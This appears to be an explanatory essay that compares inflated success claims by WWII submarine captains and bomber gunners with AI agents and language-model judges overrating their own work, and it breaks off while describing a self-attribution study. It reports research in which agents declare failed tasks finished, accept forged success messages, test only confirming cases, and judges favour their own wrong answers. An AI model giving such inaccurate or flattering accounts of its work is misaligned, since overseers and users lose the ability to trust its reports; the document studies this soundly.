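# When an actor grades its own success: inflated claims in war and in AI, and what independence corrects

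## How claims are compared with outcomes

People and organisations often report on whether their own actions succeeded, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry out tasks now do the same. Researchers who check these reports against independent evidence have often found more reported successes than real ones. Much of the evidence comes from military claims that historians later compared with enemy records, and from experiments that let researchers inspect the results of an AI system's work directly. This matters because other people act on the reports. A commander plans the next operation around the enemy's supposed losses, and an AI developer may use reported successes to decide which behaviour to reinforce in training.

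Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish what an AI system reports from what happened. The system may tell a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The system that tried to make the booking is the *actor*. Its message to the customer is a *claim*, a statement by the actor, or by someone close to it, that an action succeeded. The *verified outcome* is what happened, according to evidence that the actor did not produce. The *assessor* is whoever or whatever decides whether the action succeeded. The actor is its own assessor if the customer simply accepts the message, but not if a separate program looks up the reservation.

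Some of the actors and assessors are AI systems. An *AI agent* pursues a goal that a user sets, and may use tools such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A *model judge* is a language model that scores a model's output or actions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such judges as a cheap substitute for human markers. A *reward model* learns to predict ratings, usually human ones. The most common type, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), learns from pairs of texts in which people preferred one to the other. Developers use a reward model's scores to train another model, so errors in the scores shape that model as well as distorting reports.

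### The reported success rate

Suppose that an actor makes many attempts and an assessor calls each one a success or a failure. Three quantities determine what share of the attempts the assessor will report as successes:

- p, the true success rate, is the share of attempts that really succeed.
- T, the true-pass rate, is the share of real successes that the assessor calls successes.
- F, the false-pass rate, is the share of real failures that the assessor calls successes.

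Out of N attempts, pN succeed, and the assessor passes pTN of them. The other (1 − p)N attempts fail, and the assessor passes (1 − p)FN of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the reported success rate, R:

R = pT + (1 − p)F

The *inflation ratio* is claimed successes divided by verified successes, or R/p. A ratio of 2 means two claimed successes for every verified one. A ratio of 1 means only that the totals agree. Many individual claims can still be wrong if there are as many missed successes as false claims.

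Epidemiologists have long used this equation. A survey that tests people for a disease yields an "apparent prevalence", the share who test positive, which differs from the true prevalence when the test makes mistakes. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, simulated a disease that 20% of a population had, with a test that caught about 93% of cases and wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy people. On average, 27% of each sample tested positive. They add that "test" here covers any means of classifying individuals, so the same arithmetic can also apply to a submarine captain's claims. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges and point out that a judge that marks every answer correct has a T and an F of 100%, and a reported success rate of 100%, however bad the answers are. A high T therefore doesn't show that an assessor is good unless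 F is also known.

### Torpedo attacks in the Pacific

The figures for American submarine warfare against Japan in the Second World War are unusually complete. The Submarine Operations Research Group, analysts on the staff of Admiral Charles Lockwood, listed every reported US submarine attack with its claimed result. John D. Alden, a retired US Navy commander who had served on three war patrols, spent years matching the claims against Japanese loss records and decoded Japanese radio messages, and published the totals in *The Submarine Review* in April 2010. Like the analysts, he counted all the torpedoes a submarine fired at one target as a single attack, and any damage to the target, however slight, as a success.

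The list contains 4,243 torpedo attacks and records 2,668 of them as successes. Alden found that 971 of these had missed, and he found about 116 hits among the attacks listed as misses. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Target hit | Target missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed as a success | 1,697 | 971 | 2,668 |
| Claimed as a miss | 116 | 1,459 | 1,575 |
| Total | 1,813 | 2,430 | 4,243 |

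Of the 4,243 attacks, 1,813 succeeded, so the true success rate p is about 43%. T, the share of successful attacks that were claimed as successes, is 1,697 out of 1,813, or about 94%. F, the share of failed attacks that were claimed as successes, is 971 out of 2,430, or about 40%. The formula gives 0.43 × 0.94 + 0.57 × 0.40, or about 63%, which matches the 2,668 claims out of 4,243 attacks. The inflation ratio, claimed successes divided by actual ones, is just under 1.5.

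Captains mistook misses for hits about eight times as often as they overlooked hits. Part of that imbalance arises because there were more misses than hits, and so more chances to make the first error. Comparing error rates removes this effect. Captains claimed 40% of their misses as hits and overlooked 6% of their hits, a ratio of about six to one. Their claims were still quite informative. Had they claimed 63% of their attacks at random, T and F would both have been 63%, instead of 94% and 40%.

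All this depends on the quality of the verified outcomes, but a large part of the inflation would probably remain after any correction to them. Alden allows for "probably minor inaccuracies", and slight damage is likely to have left fewer traces in the records than a sinking. But for the inflation to disappear, the records would have to be missing 855 real hits, nearly half the number they confirm (1,813). According to an earlier article in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, decoded messages, though sketchy and incomplete, confirmed most of the officially credited sinkings and most of the damage in Japan's postwar summaries. Alden's count is also more favorable to the captains than the postwar committee's recount of Japanese shipping losses, which left out small merchant ships and did not assess damage.

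Experiments with AI agents can produce the same kind of table sooner. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots by writing code, and compared each agent's final report with a verifier's verdict, which the agent could not see. The Astra configuration reported success on 98% of its successful attempts and 15% of its failed ones. For one configuration built on Anthropic's Opus, the figures were 97% and 34%, which are close to the submarine captains' T and F. For another Opus configuration, they were 88% and 27%.

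Some of the AI attempts ended without any claim of success or failure, which complicates the figures. The two Opus configurations correctly reported failure on only 37% and 29% of their failed attempts, and many of the others contained no verdict. Excluding the attempts without a verdict raises F to about 48% for both configurations and to about 18% for Astra. Either calculation is valid, but a reader comparing false-pass rates across studies needs to know which one the researchers used.

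### Why inflation is worst where success is rare

The captains' T and F describe how they judged hits and misses. Suppose that these habits had stayed the same while the attacks themselves became much less or much more successful:

| True success rate (p) | Reported success rate (R) | Inflation ratio (R/p) | Share of success claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.6% | 8.5 | 89% |
| 43% (actual) | 62.9% | 1.5 | 36% |
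| 90% | 88.2% | 0.98 | 5% |

If 5% of attacks succeeded, a thousand attacks would include 50 hits, and captains would claim 47 of them. They would also claim about 380 of the 950 misses. They would make so many false claims because there would be far more misses to mistake for hits, not because they were more careless or less honest than the real captains. If 90% of attacks succeeded, misses would be rare, and the captains would slightly understate their results.

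Rearranging the formula as R = F + p(T − F) makes the reason easier to see. When nothing succeeds, the reported rate is F, which was 40% for the captains. It rises towards T as real success becomes more common, but more slowly than the true rate. With the captains' figures, a gain of ten percentage points in true success would have added only about five to the reported rate. The two rates are equal when p is F/(F + 1 − T), which is about 86% for the captains. Lee and colleagues work through an example of a model judge with a T of 90% and an F of 30%, and find that the rates are equal at 75%. The judge's scores overstate the model's success rate below that level and understate it above.

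Even a very small F can inflate the count if successes are rare enough. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulated tests for many strains of an infection, each of which gave a false alarm for only 0.25% of the people without the strain. Most strains still appeared more common than they were, because most were very rare. The tests also missed a fifth of real cases, but by the formula, the missed cases outnumber the false alarms only for strains that more than about 1.2% of people carry.

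This argument shows only what could happen. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarises work in which David Hemenway used it against surveys implying that Americans use guns in self-defence millions of times a year. Kleck and Gertz (1997), whose survey Hemenway was criticising, replied that he had offered no credible evidence that their respondents were reporting incidents that never took place. Hemenway had also compared the survey totals with other evidence and judged them invalid, so his case did not rest on the arithmetic alone. Their objection still has some force against the arithmetic by itself, which shows that a small F would produce a large overestimate but does not establish what F is. For the submarines, Alden's matching of claims to records provides that figure.

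T and F may change as a task becomes harder, although the table assumes they stay constant. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sorted problems by difficulty and had language models check the answers. On harder problems the models recognised fewer of the correct answers (a lower T), but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they accepted (F). A lower T would barely reduce the inflation when few attempts succeed, because nearly all the claims then come from failures. If the captains' T had halved at a true success rate of 5%, their reported rate would have fallen from about 43% to 40%, and the inflation ratio would still have been about 8.

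The last column of the table, the share of success claims that are false, equals (1 − p)F/R. It matters most to anyone relying on a particular claim. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) examined this share for mathematical problems that a model attempts repeatedly until an automatic checker accepts an answer. The more attempts the model needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. A developer who collects accepted answers as training data will therefore get a higher proportion of wrong ones on the hardest problems than on easy ones.

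Some assessors give a probability of success instead of a verdict. The formula still works if T is the average estimate for attempts that succeeded and F is the average for those that failed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 programming tasks, then had a second agent running on the same model review each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with a true success rate of 22%. The corresponding figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

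The estimates for good and bad solutions overlapped almost completely, so T and F were nearly equal. When they are exactly equal, p drops out of the formula and the reported rate is the same whatever the real success rate. A reviewer that gives every solution a 75% chance of success therefore looks well calibrated on fairly easy work and far too optimistic on hard work. In *AgentTime* (2026), the later models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also overestimated their final scores on programming tasks, by an average of 20 percentage points. On one very hard task, two models guessed that they would score around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5% on hidden tests.

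### What can raise the false-pass rate

An assessor with an F of 40% passes 40% of failures, and may do so for several reasons. A captain may be unable to see the target, or may see something ambiguous and give himself the benefit of the doubt. He may also know that his superiors reward high scores. With an AI system, training may also have favoured whatever a grader accepts as success. The cause can't be identified from F alone, because each of these can produce the same entry in the table and several can operate at once.

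Alden's evidence suggests that poor visibility and generous interpretation explain at least some of the inflated claims. Torpedoes that exploded too early, close to a ship, could look like direct hits. Scores of patrol reports claimed damage because the crew had heard explosions, or because no ship was in sight when the submarine surfaced later. About 65% of the damage claims turned out to be misses, compared with 20% of the claimed sinkings. Captains could have made these errors honestly, although the totals don't rule out that some lied.

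Even a single well-documented error can be hard to classify. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through household tasks in a simulator that sometimes made their actions go wrong. When one agent tried to eat a piece of bread, the simulator made it drop the bread. The agent noticed that its hand was empty, inferred that it had finished eating, and reported progress. This looks like an honest mistake, but the agent settled on the favourable interpretation even though the bread was still in plain view on the floor and its own hunger reading had not changed.

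Different causes of inflated claims call for different remedies. A better view of the target would help a captain who cannot tell a hit from a near miss, but it would do much less for one whose promotion depends on the count. Researchers can begin to tell the causes apart by changing one condition at a time. For example, they can show the actor's evidence to an assessor who did not take the action and has nothing to gain from the result.

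## What the actor can see of its own results

An actor may wrongly claim success simply because it sees only part of what happened. When several actors work together, they may also count one success several times, even if each accurately describes what it saw. Both errors probably inflated the claims of the American bomber crews who attacked the French city of Lille on 9 October 1942, and German loss records show how large the combined effect was.

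### The Lille raid

The Eighth Air Force had begun daylight raids from England with American heavy bombers in August 1942, partly to find out whether the bombers could fight off German fighters. The Lille raid was its largest so far. Sixty-nine bombers attacked a steelworks and a locomotive works. British and American fighters escorted them, but the German pilots largely ignored the escort and concentrated on the bombers, four of which did not return.

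The crews first claimed 56 German fighters destroyed, 26 probably destroyed and 20 damaged. According to *The Daylight Bombing Experiment*, a chapter of the official US history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, this total of 102 would have been more than 15% of Germany's estimated fighter strength in western Europe. British intelligence doubted the claims because no more than 60 fighters could have reached the bombers.

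Similar figures soon appeared in the press. *U.S. Bombers' Big Raid*, a report sent from England on 10 October, listed 48 aircraft destroyed, 38 probably destroyed and 19 damaged. In New Zealand, the Bay of Plenty Times' *Great Air Victory* (1942) reported that no other single combat had brought down so many enemy fighters. Hansard (1942), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that a member of the House of Commons asked on 20 October how many aircraft the Germans had lost. The minister who replied spoke of "heavy casualties" but gave no number, and said he had nothing to add to the official reports.

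The Americans revised the claims twice:

| Count for Lille | Destroyed | Probably destroyed | Damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 56 | 26 | 20 | 102 |
| Revision of 24 October 1942 | 25 | 38 | 44 | 107 |
| Revision of January 1943 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 57 |
| German records | 1, at most 2 | – | 0 | at most 2 |

The October revision more than halved the number of fighters claimed as destroyed, but it raised the other two categories so much that the total went up, still far above the British limit of 60. The January total fell just below that limit. German records show one fighter destroyed in the battle and none damaged, though the combat may have indirectly caused the loss of a second fighter that day. Even the January total was therefore at least 28 times too high. Counting only the fighters claimed as destroyed, the inflation ratio was at least 28 for the first report and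 more than 10 for the January revision.

The German figures deserve more trust than the American ones because the Germans were counting their own aircraft. Their air ministry compiled the figures to work out how many replacements it needed and to keep its personnel records. The Americans had equally good information about their own losses, since they could see which bombers had not come back, but neither side could count the other's losses this way.

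### How one lost fighter becomes several claims

An average American bomber had ten machine guns and six gunnery positions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *World War II Aerial Victory Credits*. The bombers that attacked Lille therefore had about 400 gunnery positions between them. Suppose a fighter flies through such a formation, five gunners in different bombers fire at it, and it goes down. Each gunner sees his own tracer bullets and then the fighter falling, but he can't tell whose bullets hit it. After landing, each truthfully reports that he fired at a fighter and that it went down. If the intelligence officers add up these reports without matching them, they count one lost fighter as five.

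No gunner in this example has mistaken a surviving fighter for a lost one, so the false-pass rate, F, could be zero and the total would still be five times too high. Asking each gunner who else had fired might correct it, but better eyesight would not. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* says that one real loss could turn into a dozen claims in this way. As late as 24 August 1942, however, the training manual on interrogating bomber crews did not list a question about whether other bombers had been firing at the same fighter. The manual drew heavily on British methods, and the British had little experience of daylight bomber battles over Europe.

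VIII Bomber Command was soon trying to match the reports. Its *Analysis of Enemy Aircraft Encountered* (1942) covers a raid on the submarine base at Lorient on 21 October, in which 15 bombers met 36 fighters. In one entry, a gunner fired at a fighter and it burst into flames. A crewmate confirmed this, but said that a gunner in a second bomber had hit it too. The analysts gave the credit to a third bomber, whose tail gunner had also fired at it. Elsewhere, two crews each described a fighter breaking up, one at 12:47 and the other at 12:50. The analysts thought both had seen the same aircraft and kept only one claim. Their final count was ten fighters destroyed, four probably destroyed and three damaged. Crew members had seen only one of the ten crash. The other nine had gone down in flames or broken up in the air.

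Duplicate claims probably explain only part of the Lille figures. If gunners had claimed each of two lost fighters a dozen times, that would account for 24 of the 56 claims, and most of the other 32 would have to be for fighters that got home. A gunner had a narrow field of view and only moments to judge a fast-moving aircraft, and a fighter that dived away trailing smoke could disappear before he saw whether it crashed. He was also promised a decoration for his first kill, which gave him little reason to be more cautious.

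Adding up individual scores presents the same difficulty. When two American fighter pilots shot down one aircraft, the Army Air Forces usually gave each of them half a credit, which kept the total right. But every member of a night-fighter crew received a full credit, so the credits add up to more than the number of aircraft destroyed. The service quickly gave up trying to credit bomber gunners systematically, because witnesses couldn't tell which bomber had destroyed a fighter, let alone which gunner. Submarines had much less of this trouble, with shared credits making up only 26 of the 2,668 claimed torpedo successes in Alden's figures.

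### Stricter rules for the same witnesses

The Lille claims led VIII Bomber Command to question crews more rigorously, and by the end of the year officers commonly drew diagrams of the combats behind each claim. Under definitions the command issued on 5 January 1943, a fighter counted as destroyed if a witness had seen it go down completely enveloped in flames, break up in the air, or lose a whole wing or its whole tail. A single-engined fighter also counted if its pilot bailed out. Flames from the engine alone or a lost wheel were not enough, because American aircraft had often landed safely with serious damage. "Probably destroyed" meant that the fire or damage seemed too severe for a safe landing, and "damaged" meant that a witness had seen some part come off. Officers were also to make every effort to keep two gunners from getting credit for the same fighter.

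The command then applied these rules to every claim made since the start of operations:

| All claims to 3 January 1943 | Old standards | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 223 | 89 |
| Probably destroyed | 88 | 140 |
| Damaged | 99 | 47 |
| Total | 410 | 276 |

The number counted as destroyed fell by 60%, which did much to satisfy the critics. But the number counted as probably destroyed rose by more than half, which suggests that many claims had only moved down a category. The total for the two categories fell from 311 to 229, or by about a quarter. The reviewers could discard duplicates and reclassify weak claims, but they still relied on what the crews had seen.

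A raid on an aircraft depot at Romilly-sur-Seine on 20 December 1942 shows the limits of that evidence most clearly. According to *The War Against the Sub Pens*, another chapter of the official history, the crews claimed 53 fighters destroyed and reported seeing seven enemy aircraft crash. The British Air Ministry allowed for duplicates and suggested about 30 as a reasonable figure. The January review reduced it to 21. German records suggest that the Americans shot down only two, and that three more losses may have been indirect results of the raid. Even the reported crashes, the strongest evidence a crew could offer, outnumbered all the losses the raid could have caused. Several crews may have watched the same fighter hit the ground.

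These errors could mislead commanders about whether the raids were worth the losses. On 2 January 1943 General Ira Eaker, who had led VIII Bomber Command through its first raids, wrote that his bombers were shooting down more than six fighters for every bomber lost, and called this "an excellent exchange". At Lille and Romilly together, the Americans lost ten bombers and the Germans lost between three and seven fighters.

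The first raid on Germany itself, against the port of Wilhelmshaven on 27 January 1943, came three weeks after the new rules. *Over Germany*, a later chapter of the history, gives the original claims as 22 destroyed, 14 probably destroyed and 13 damaged, when perhaps seven fighters were actually shot down. The inflation ratio, about 3, was much lower than at Lille. The rules may have contributed, and crews seem to have become more cautious. Some of the improvement would have come without either, because the gunners shot down a larger share of the fighters they faced, about seven of just over 100, compared with one or two of at most 60 at Lille. The same rate of mistakes produces less inflation when real successes are more common. Claims from later air battles that the historians checked against German records were still often inaccurate and usually too high.

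### AI agents that test their own work

An AI agent that writes a program can usually run it and look at the result, so it should have a much better view of its own success than a gunner who could not follow a smoking fighter to the ground. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ten agents gained from this advantage. The agents worked through a computer's command line, and each attempted the same 89 tasks three times.

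An agent may change its work after checking it, so testing the final result does not show whether the check was right. The researchers therefore had to recover the version the agent had checked. They had three language models read the record of each run, find the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and note whether its next checks exposed an error. They then started a fresh copy of the task, repeated the agent's commands up to that point, and ran the official tests on the result.

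One task was to complete a proof that a computer could check. The agent tried to compile its first complete version, received an error message, corrected the proof and passed. When the researchers later replayed the first version, it failed the official test. They recorded a detected error because the agent had received the error message. If the agent had only checked that the proof file existed and moved on, they would have recorded a missed error.

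The agents checked their first complete solution in more than 99% of runs. On average, their checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions and found nothing wrong with 90.25% of the correct ones. The second figure is T, the true-pass rate. F is about 38%, since nearly all of the remaining wrong solutions passed and a few checks gave no usable result. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were correct. These rates are close to those of the submarine captains in the previous section:

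| | Submarine captains | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (p) | 43% | 32% |
| True-pass rate (T) | 94% | 90% |
| False-pass rate (F) | 40% | about 38% |
| Share of "success" verdicts that were right | 64% | 52% |
| Share of "failure" verdicts that were right | 93% | 93% |

Most of the difference in the fourth row comes from the difference in the first row. If the agents' first solutions had been right as often as the torpedo attacks, about 64% of their passes would have been correct too. In both cases, a report of failure was strong evidence, much stronger than a report of success.

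The similarity may be a coincidence. A captain looking at a distant ship and an agent running tests make mistakes for different reasons, and the agents' average depends on which models and tasks the researchers chose. Agents caught between 49% and 72% of their wrong solutions, which implies an F between about 28% and 51%. The results also depend on definitions, since a narrow check, such as confirming that a file exists, counted as a pass if it succeeded. The researchers compared the three language models' readings with 20 records that people had corrected, and agreement ranged from 77% to 87% across the models.

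More capable agents did not generally catch a larger share of their mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong first solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%. GPT-5.5's passes were still more trustworthy because its first solutions were right about half the time, compared with only 12% for Qwen3.5-9B. Of the solutions each model passed, 64% of GPT-5.5's were correct and 30% of Qwen3.5-9B's. The mistakes a capable model still makes may be harder to spot, but the study did not test this.

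The checks did help the agents improve their work. The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and average accuracy rose from 32% for the first complete solutions to 57% at the end of the runs. The table above describes how well the agents judged their first solutions, before any repairs.

### Tests that leave the error out of view

An agent can run almost any test, but it has to think of the right one. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that built a document service and wrote its own tests for it. The service correctly tied certain data to the user who had requested it. When the researchers deliberately introduced a fault that tied the data to the login session instead, the service passed all the agent's tests because none of them covered this behaviour. An independent verifier found the fault.

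More tests won't necessarily help if they all share the same gap. In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI models wrote programs to check whether solutions to a task were correct, then tested them on examples. One program treated a missing optional input as empty when it should have used a documented default value. Every example that the program was supposed to accept included the input, so the tests never revealed the mistake. *VerifierBench* calls this "confirmatory self-testing". The model had shown that its program accepted the solutions it expected, but had not tried the other solutions that the task allowed.

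Errors are also easy to miss in work that the agent regards as finished. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including versions built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on developing software features in stages, each building on the agent's own earlier code. The researchers ran hidden tests after every stage but did not tell the agent the results. After a failed stage, the agent missed the error during the next one in 94.9% of cases, and its own tests rarely went back to earlier stages. Agents produced the new behaviour correctly in 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Some of that gap probably arises because harder features cause repeated failures, whether or not the agent notices them. The researchers also found errors carried over from earlier code in 72.9% of the later stages that failed.

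### False success messages on websites

In other cases the actor receives a clear but false signal of success, as captains did when their torpedoes exploded too early. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation for AI agents that use websites. They built 519 pairs of tasks on seven websites they ran themselves. Both tasks in a pair had the same instructions and standard for success, but in one the researchers made something on the website go wrong. They judged each attempt by the data on the website's server at the end, regardless of what the agent reported.

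One kind of interference was a forged success message. The agent pressed a button, and the website replied as if the request had gone through, although nothing on the server had changed. The agent could discover this by checking the order, message or setting it had meant to change. In one task, an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return, received the forged reply, and declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. The same agent completed the task on the unaltered website.

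Six agents that read the text of web pages made 504 attempts at tasks with forged messages, and 70% of the attempts failed, ranging from 62% to 94% depending on the model. The same agents failed about 44% of all 519 tasks when the websites worked normally, so the forged messages did not cause all of these failures. But forged messages led to a higher failure rate than any other kind of interference tested on a similar scale.

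Across all kinds of interference, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. Declaring a run finished is not always a claim of success, because an agent may also stop when it gives up. Still, a system that treats the end of a run as proof of completion would often be wrong. Giving the agents more steps would probably help little, because most of them stopped on their own.

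The researchers also recruited people to attempt 140 of the tasks. Interference of all kinds lowered their success rate on the first try by 10 percentage points, from 76% to 66%. It lowered the six agents' rates by 18 to 28 points on the full set of tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the people did not attempt every task, but it suggests that the agents could have found much of the evidence they missed. The shopping agent had used only five of its 40 allowed steps, and looking at the order page again would have taken one or two more.

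## How language models judge their own work

An agent can have all the evidence and still judge its own work too generously. Researchers have measured two forms of this leniency in language models. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to score its own outputs above those of others. Researchers measure it by asking a model to judge several answers to the same question, including one it wrote, usually without telling it who wrote each. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same action higher when the conversation presents it as the model's own. To measure this, researchers keep the action fixed and change only the conversation around it.

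A model may be right to prefer its own answer, because that answer may be the best. This can't justify self-attribution bias, because the same action is as good or bad in one conversation as in another.

### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then chose the better of two summaries. The models tended to choose their own, but GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89% when the order of the summaries was swapped. The researchers therefore averaged the results over both orders.

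GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same pattern. These results fit the idea that recognition causes the preference, but the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it.

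Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require recognition. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a finished text is to a model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

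perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model's perplexity on a text is 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. Models mostly generate tokens to which they assign a high probability, so their own text tends to have a low perplexity for them. A judge that gives higher scores to low-perplexity text would therefore favour its own answers, even without identifying them as its own.

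The researchers used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 also preferred it 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 still chose its own 57.5% of the time. These are the true-pass rate (T) and false-pass rate (F) for the verdict "my answer is better". The overall inflation was still slight because real successes were common. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, and GPT-4 preferred it in 90%.

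Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they tested their familiarity explanation on six weaker models. Four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge or another model had written the answer, which supports the explanation.

### Separating deserved from undeserved preference

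Neither explanation is needed if a strong model prefers its own answers because they are better. This is hard to rule out with summaries or casual conversation. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, which have answers that can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The researchers looked only at comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct, so that they could separate deserved from undeserved preference.

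Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer on the mathematics problems, it was correct about 95% to 97% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on the mathematics problems and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. More capable models generally made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

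Both findings can hold because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose a model is right in 96 of 100 such comparisons and wrong in four. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four, 97% of its choices in its own favour are correct, even though it chose its own answer in 75% of the comparisons where it was wrong.

Even those three cases may not show favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by having judges repeat such comparisons with their own inferior answer replaced by another model's inferior answer to the same question. If a judge simply couldn't tell which answer was right, it should have voted for the replacement about as often as for its own.

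The table gives a few of their results. The last column shows how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's.

| Judge and task | Chance of voting for its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65% | +23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62% | +19 points |
| Gemma-2-27B, multiple choice | 43% | +1 point |
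| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21% | −4 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty of this kind accounted for 89.6% of the apparent undeserved self-preference. The remaining 10.4% was uneven, with some large models still clearly favouring their own mistakes on the multiple-choice questions and many judges showing no bias or a slight one in the opposite direction. In the last row, which comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. That fits poorly with the recognition theory, but GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result is less secure than those for questions with known answers.

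*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a much larger effect in one case. Twelve models judged whether computer programs would pass particular tests, which the researchers could also run. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge that it would pass if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with unrelated models' programs. It must have done so for at most about 5% of their failures, since no rate can exceed 100%. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and below 2 for the two Claude models.

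The judges' own blind spots may explain part of this. GPT-5 did not notice the failures left in its programs while writing them, so it may be more likely to miss them again when judging. A developer who trained a model on its own verdicts would be rewarding it for failures it had wrongly passed, whether because of favouritism or blind spots.

### When the authors' names are hidden

Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to stop models favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Because both figures describe the same answer, a model that simply writes good answers is not counted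 as favouring itself.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers revealed the names, the average gap shrank by only 0.09 places. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them more than two places higher, which can happen when a strict judge scores everyone else's answers even more strictly.

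Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so these rankings don't show which judges were right. Perhaps the models just have different standards for a good medical answer, and each writes answers that fit its own.

Other experiments have found little or no preference for a model's own work once they allow for quality. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, the effect was small and came mainly from one of three judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, films and research papers. All five favoured model-written text. They each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text was about two percentage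 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. The models made recognisably different choices, and seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own selections. But this preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This fits the idea that self-preference depends mostly on familiar wording, although choosing story elements is a rather unusual task.

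### One action rated in three settings

Self-attribution bias appears when a model checks something that it has just done, as a programming assistant does when a user asks it to review its own changes. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Claude, in three settings:

- In a *fresh context*, the action appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, and the model rates it.
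- In the *previous-turn* setting, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the *same-turn* setting, the model produces the action and the rating in a single reply.

One group of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in published software. The models wrote patches (changes to the code) and rated each one on a ten-point scale for how likely it was to be correct. The researchers then ran the official tests to see which patches worked. They had picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be plausible but incorrect.

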